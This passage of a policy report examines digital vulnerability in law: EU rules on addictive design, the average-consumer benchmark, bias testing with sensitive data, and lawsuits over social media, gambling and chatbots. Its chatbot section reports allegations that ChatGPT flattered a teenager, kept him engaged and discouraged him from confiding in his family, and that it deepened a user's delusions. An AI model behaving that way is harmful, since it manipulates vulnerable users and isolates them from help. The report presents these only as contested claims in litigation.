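Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and some interactions with AI. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This fills a gap, because an app that keeps people scrolling makes money even if they buy nothing. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions are this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposed law on children's safety online that the Commission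 presented in September 2026.

The main remedy is an off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises this reasoning and compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. She also reports that 58% of the public consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. The figure covers only those respondents, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want.

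Her argument is strong even without the survey. If nine in ten users leave their settings unchanged, an off switch changes the feed for at most one in ten, while turning the feature off by default changes it for nine in ten. The people who most need the switch may also be the least likely to use it, because a feature is addictive when it weakens their ability to stop. Someone who likes autoplay could turn it back on with one tap. The Commission's worry would be justified if companies then pestered everyone to turn it back on, though Article 10 might forbid some of that.

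Article 17 identifies a harmful design but leaves the user to deal with it. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature that users can turn off can still be illegal as manipulation under Article 10. If not, companies could use the off switch as a defence.

The proposal goes further for children. Article 14 would require companies to disable virtual currencies by default for minors in products that are directed at minors or that minors are known to use, and only a parent could approve turning the currencies on. The proposal would also ban gambling-like features for minors. BEUC, the consumer organisation, wants to ban premium virtual currencies and paid loot boxes (packages of random prizes in games) for adults as well as children. This would also protect adults with a gambling addiction, and nobody would have to check ages. But it would take a harmless amusement away from many adults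 who spend a few euros a month.

### Who should be the normal consumer?

Fernandes and Palumbo still described the act as a proposal on 1 December. If Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it in its present form, it will apply twelve months after it enters into force. The Commission estimates that the whole package, including tougher enforcement, could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure includes a value for lost time, so much of the benefit would not be money saved.

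Helberger and colleagues want the law to start from digital vulnerability, which all users share. A court would then judge a personalised practice by what the seller could do to the people the practice reached. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in their policy brief that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If so, a law that protects only unusual customers treats how the market normally works as an exception.

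The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, has argued for keeping the average consumer as the benchmark. There are good reasons for this. Judges have used the average consumer since the 1990s, so traders can roughly predict what is lawful. The rule also covers small shops that have a website but no persuasion profiles. If every consumer counted as vulnerable, the owner of such a shop might have to design for the most easily misled customer, and a label that said "contains nuts" in small type could become a legal risk.

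The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2024 that a consumer can still count as "average" when cognitive biases impair their decisions. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance. National courts can therefore consider how an offer's presentation affects ordinary people. But they still have to imagine one person looking at one offer, and when a system shows each customer a different version, there is no single offer to judge.

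The choice of benchmark matters most where the law has no specific ban. A fake countdown is blacklisted, so the result is the same under either benchmark. No specific ban covers the app that sends discounts after midnight, so a judge has to apply a general test. The average consumer might resist one such message, and the reworded Article 5(3) probably doesn't apply. Under a test based on digital vulnerability, however, the judge would consider that the discounts are timed for when this customer gives in. Adding a rule about personalised practices, and keeping the average-consumer test for everything else, would cover this case without affecting shopkeepers who don't personalise.

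Businesses also raise concerns about privacy and workability. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues that rules based on categories such as age or health could conflict with protections in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This objection is stronger against longer lists of vulnerable people than against rules on design. CCIA, an association of technology companies, accepts in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention. This again treats vulnerability as an attribute of particular consumers.

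Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Osborne Clarke suggested that consumer education and more uniform national rules might bring quicker benefits than changing a well-established definition. Three retail associations, quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked legislators to concentrate on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to spare companies that already comply. They have a point, because many of the tricks on the new blacklist are probably illegal already. Domínguez de Olazábal supports the blacklist because the tricks spread even though regulators could already challenge them case by case, and a list of named practices is easier to enforce.

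Brazilian law takes an approach similar to the one Helberger and colleagues propose. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 recognises the vulnerability of all consumers as a principle of consumer policy. It also forbids sellers to exploit weakness or ignorance related to a person's age, health, knowledge or social condition. A 2021 law on excessive debt also banned harassing or pressuring consumers into taking credit, especially those who are elderly, illiterate, ill or in a state of "aggravated vulnerability".

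Brazilian law thus combines a universal rule with extra concern for some people, and ordinary commerce has continued under it for more than thirty years. The extra concern also shows that the universal rule was not enough on its own. The ban on pressure does not settle the loan advertising case either, because a lender can send a polite, well-timed advertisement to a woman who is behind on her payments.

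### Sensitive data and tests for bias

European law makes discrimination harder to detect. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. One exception is explicit consent, but if many people refuse, those who agree may not be representative. A company can therefore be liable for treating ethnic groups differently without having an easy way to check whether it does.

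Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this provision as a response to the conflict between discrimination law and data protection law. High-risk uses include deciding who gets welfare benefits and who is creditworthy. The permission did not cover a bank that only used a credit model it had bought.

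In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, replacing the old rule with a new Article 4a. The article covers providers of high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, the organisations that use them, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. For the groups newly covered, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A platform could now rely on the article to check whether its advertising system shows housing ads to fewer members of an ethnic minority.

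An organisation must meet all of these strict conditions. It must show that it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must also disguise identities, control and record who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must record why using the data was strictly necessary.

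Campaigners at EDRi (2026) think the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards. In January 2026, while the text was under negotiation, the EU's data protection authorities advised legislators to keep the requirement of strict necessity and to define the permission narrowly, as National Law Review reports. Legislators kept strict necessity, but many more organisations can now hold sensitive data for this purpose, so there are more places it can leak from.

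Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that two of the conditions could cause problems. The city's engineers corrected a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a year later the model was wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often. An organisation that deleted its sensitive data after the first correction would have to collect it again to notice the reversal. The ban on sharing data could also keep out independent testers. The journalists in Amsterdam avoided this problem by sending their tests to the officials and receiving only totals, but that works only if the organisation cooperates.

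Article 4a grants a permission but creates no general duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty under Article 10, but the 2026 amendments postponed it. It now begins on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for welfare, credit, employment and most other uses on the act's main list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

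Many useful tests need no special permission. Article 9 of the GDPR does not protect data on sex, age, nationality, income or debt, so an organisation with a lawful reason can use them under the regulation's ordinary rules. Amsterdam compared applicants by nationality under these rules. A platform could also check how often it shows ads for expensive loans to people it has identified as short of money. The AI Act would not require this check, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not loan advertising.

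## How do people contest a system that makes them vulnerable?

People who think a system has hurt them can sue without waiting for a regulator. In court, the claimant often takes the production view and blames the design, while the company takes the attribute view and argues that she was ill or unhappy before she opened the app.

### Addictive design in Los Angeles

Kaley, a Californian whom court papers call K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. At twenty she took Google and Meta to trial in Los Angeles, arguing that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her case was a *bellwether*, a test trial that helps both sides estimate the value of many similar claims.

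Her lawyers had a legal reason to focus on design. Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen. A girl hurt far more by cruel comments than by autoplay would still have to sue over autoplay. Claimants in these cases argue for something like the production view partly because they have few other legal options under the statute.

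Meta's lawyers went through Kaley's health records and pointed to bullying and a turbulent home. The company also said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But under California law, social media did not have to be the only cause. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a *substantial factor* in her harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one.

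On 25 March 2026, a jury found against Meta and YouTube (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, although there is no unique way to divide responsibility between causes that interact. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July both companies appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

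The verdict is weak evidence about social media in general, because the jurors heard about only one life.

A second trial, in which two teenagers were suing together, was due to begin in November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before it, Meta a few days before, and Snap on the morning of 2 November, all on confidential terms. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and critic of Snap, told Bansal that the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. A settlement compensates the claimant but produces no ruling on the platform's design, and the public may never see the evidence.

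### Chatbots and the history a user brings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company designed the chatbot to remember what users confided, flatter them and keep them talking, and that the chatbot discouraged Adam from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations went on.

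In its answer that November, OpenAI wrote that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are allegations and defences, not findings. Adam's history could help either side. It makes it less likely that ChatGPT first put him at risk, but if he described his state of mind to the chatbot, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

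Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused Setzer's death.

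More suits have followed. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of their accusations resemble those that states made against Meta and settled in August.

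### Taking the victim as found

In 1889 an eleven-year-old in Wisconsin lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The classmate had an earlier injury there, which became infected, and he lost the use of the leg. The state's supreme court held the kicker liable for the whole injury, though he could not have expected it. Under this rule, known as the *eggshell skull* or *thin skull* rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm even if the victim was unusually vulnerable to it.

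California's standard jury instructions contain the same rule. Jurors must compensate the claimant for all the harm the defendant's wrongful conduct caused, even if a healthier person would not have suffered it. They may not award damages for a condition she already had, but they must compensate her if the defendant's conduct made it worse.

Suppose a company negligently designs an app, and an ordinary user needs $5,000 of therapy as a result. A user with a history of depression needs $100,000 of therapy, but would have needed $20,000 without the app. The company owes her the $80,000 difference, and it cannot reduce this to $5,000 by showing that most users would have coped. The rule compares her therapy costs with what they would have been under a different design, so the company also pays for harm that arises from the interaction between the design and her illness.

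She can therefore admit her depression and still win. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit against OpenAI in which the claimant's bipolar disorder is part of his own case. He says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them.

A defendant can still use the prior condition to argue that the harm would have happened anyway. The rule also applies only once the claimant has established a wrong. If a design is safe for nearly everyone and the company had no reason to expect an unusually susceptible user, it may not have been negligent. But rare conditions can be foreseeable. In the 1960s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that workmen who dug up a London pavement should have guarded the hole to protect blind pedestrians too. Similarly, a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some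 of them will be depressed.

It is harder to prove what a company knew about a particular customer. Lee Gibson sued the betting exchange Betfair over his losses, arguing that it knew or should have known that he was a problem gambler. The trial judge found that it did not. In the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, his negligence claim depended on overturning that finding. He lost the appeal in December 2025, according to *Court of Appeal Judgment in "Landmark" Gambling Dispute*, a notice from the barristers' chambers 3VB.

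### A gambler's consent

Another English gambler, whom the courts call RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming under data protection law. Between 2017 and 2019 the company built a profile of him, mainly from his transactions, and sent him targeted offers. He said the offers fed his compulsive gambling and made him lose more money. The company replied that he had consented.

RTM's own argument was mostly about design. He complained that the cookie banner offered only an "accept and close" button, and he believed he had turned marketing off. According to the company's records, he opted in to marketing in July 2017 and ticked the boxes on new terms in April 2018. He said he had not read the privacy policy, and that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the material go away.

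In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice found for him in the High Court on a different ground, holding that his addiction had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not freely consented. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Autonomy and assisted dying / suicide* quotes her description of marketing that is directed at people "whose autonomous ability to resist that selling is substantially diminished" and that may diminish their control further. Her reasoning combined the two views, because the marketing strengthened the craving that led him to consent.

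The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. A court decides whether that act was free, specific, informed and unambiguous by looking at the communications and the relationship between the parties, not at the customer's state of mind. Otherwise no company could be sure of complying, since any customer might have a hidden addiction or be acting under blackmail.

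The judgment is awkward for the production view. Warby did examine the arrangement first, asking whether the company clearly had more power than its customers in general. He thought it did not, and RTM's addiction could not change that. A test that examines only the arrangement can therefore favour the company when the arrangement works tolerably for most people but badly for a few. The version of the production view in which design and susceptibility interact would require the court to consider those few as well.

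Warby left two other routes open. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose, his consent might not be unambiguous. It might also be unfair to use his data when the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised his ability to choose. Because this second route covers what the company should have known, the company could not escape it by declining to look at its own records. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies that hold signs of vulnerability to document how they respond.

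RTM's separate claims about unfairness are still undecided. He also asked the UK Supreme Court to rule on whether consent has a subjective element. On 28 September 2026, the court gave him permission to appeal on part of his case, according to its *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026).

### Who has to prove it?

The woman in rent arrears would struggle under any of these rules, because the platform and the lender hold the records. Albert, Sax and Helberger take their proposal for a reversed burden of proof from a 2024 report by Hans Micklitz and colleagues. Once a claimant produced some indication of an unfair practice, the trader would have to explain it and disclose the relevant evidence. The woman might show that expensive loans filled her feed in the week after she searched for help, and the platform would have to explain why.

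European discrimination law already works much like this. Once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

The burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence doesn't settle it. Suppose 100 people sue a lender, 60 of them were targeted, and half of the cases in each group have no usable records. Putting the burden on claimants means that 30 people who were targeted lose, while putting it on the lender means that 20 people who were not targeted win. Putting the burden on the lender is easier to justify when the lender could have kept the records but didn't.

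One objection is that companies would have to prove negatives. Warby raised it against a proposal to make consent depend on what the company knew about a customer's addiction. The company would have had to show that the customer's judgement was unimpaired, or that it neither knew nor ought to have known of any impairment. This burden would also give companies a reason to keep detailed records on every customer for years in case one sued, which would recreate the protection paradox.

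RTM's case suggests a further drawback to reversing the burden of proof. Data protection law already requires a company to demonstrate that a customer consented. Partly because companies could not have met that burden under a subjective test, the Court of Appeal chose a narrower test. If legislators reverse the burden for "exploiting vulnerability", judges may respond by reading the phrase narrowly, and claimants could lose the advantage the change gave them.

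Compulsory disclosure avoids some of these problems. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The rules are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They would help someone an app had made ill more than someone it had steered into debt, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

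### Refusing a system

Lawsuits usually come after the damage, but people can also try to stop a system before it starts or make it impossible to continue. In 2018 the city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, its school district and the surrounding county agreed to share data on children, partly to predict which of them were at risk. Parents and local organisations feared that the predictions would mark children as future criminals, and campaigned against the agreement. The three bodies dissolved it in January 2019.

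England's exam regulator backed down faster. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, the regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, partly based on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, and a strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose a university place. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after publishing the results.

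The pupils had advantages that few other people in this report share. They all learned their results on the same morning, they could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and their parents could vote. The woman in arrears does not know that a system has classified her, and she has never met the others it classified.

It is often unclear how much a protest achieved. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol after the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had campaigned against it for years, but the chief of police cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. In *Automating Public Services*, Joanna Redden and colleagues (2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Common reasons were protests, lawsuits, critical press coverage and officials' doubts about whether a system worked, and several of these often applied to the same system. Because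 the researchers chose only systems that had been stopped, their cases cannot show how often protests fail.

### A say before it is built

Naudts argues for involving people regardless of results. He borrows from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished *oppression*, which stops people from developing and using their abilities, from *domination*, which stops them from helping to set the rules they live under. A welfare model could treat every applicant correctly and still leave them dominated, because they have no say in its rules.

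Some evidence suggests that participation changes designs. The feminicide activists who rejected a fully automatic database got two simpler tools. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would allocate deliveries, and an algorithm combined the models by a vote. In tests, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the charity's existing practice. The process also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions.

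Both groups broadly wanted the project to succeed. Participation is harder when people object to a system's purpose, as with Smart Check, where the welfare recipients' council could influence the model but not stop the pilot. When an organisation invites people to improve a system but doesn't let them reject it, it has already decided whether to use the system at all, which may be the question they care about most.

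### Predicting the judges

Chelsea Barabas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Studying Up* that the risk scores American courts use before trial treat risk as a property of the defendant and leave the court's own conduct unexamined. Their title comes from Laura Nader, who urged fellow anthropologists in 1972 to study the powerful as well as the poor.

Barabas and colleagues therefore modelled judges instead of defendants. Their score estimated how likely a judge was to impose bail that a defendant could not afford, without due process of law. They called this a "failure to adhere" to the constitution, echoing the "failure to appear" in court that ordinary tools predict for defendants. They meant the score as a provocation, not as a tool for courts to adopt.

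A judge could fairly object that her score is based on patterns in old records, and that she may have had poorer defendants than her colleagues. Much of the experiment's point is that defendants can make the same objection to their own scores. Since the objection is sound in both cases, the experiment is a better argument against scoring individuals than for scoring judges instead of defendants.

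Powerful people are also better able to refuse to have their data analysed. In 2019 France made it a crime to use judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict how they decide, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Defendants who receive risk scores in American courts have no comparable protection.

The judge model does not appear to have changed any court's practice. Plain statistics about powerful institutions have a better record. In a lawsuit over New York's stop-and-frisk policy, the criminologist Jeffrey Fagan analysed police records of 4.4 million stops and found that race helped predict who was stopped, even after he allowed for local crime. In August 2013 a federal judge ruled that the city's practice was unconstitutional. Recorded stops fell from about 686,000 in 2011 to about 46,000 in 2014, but most of the fall came before the ruling, when the police were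 under pressure from the lawsuit, the press and a mayoral election.
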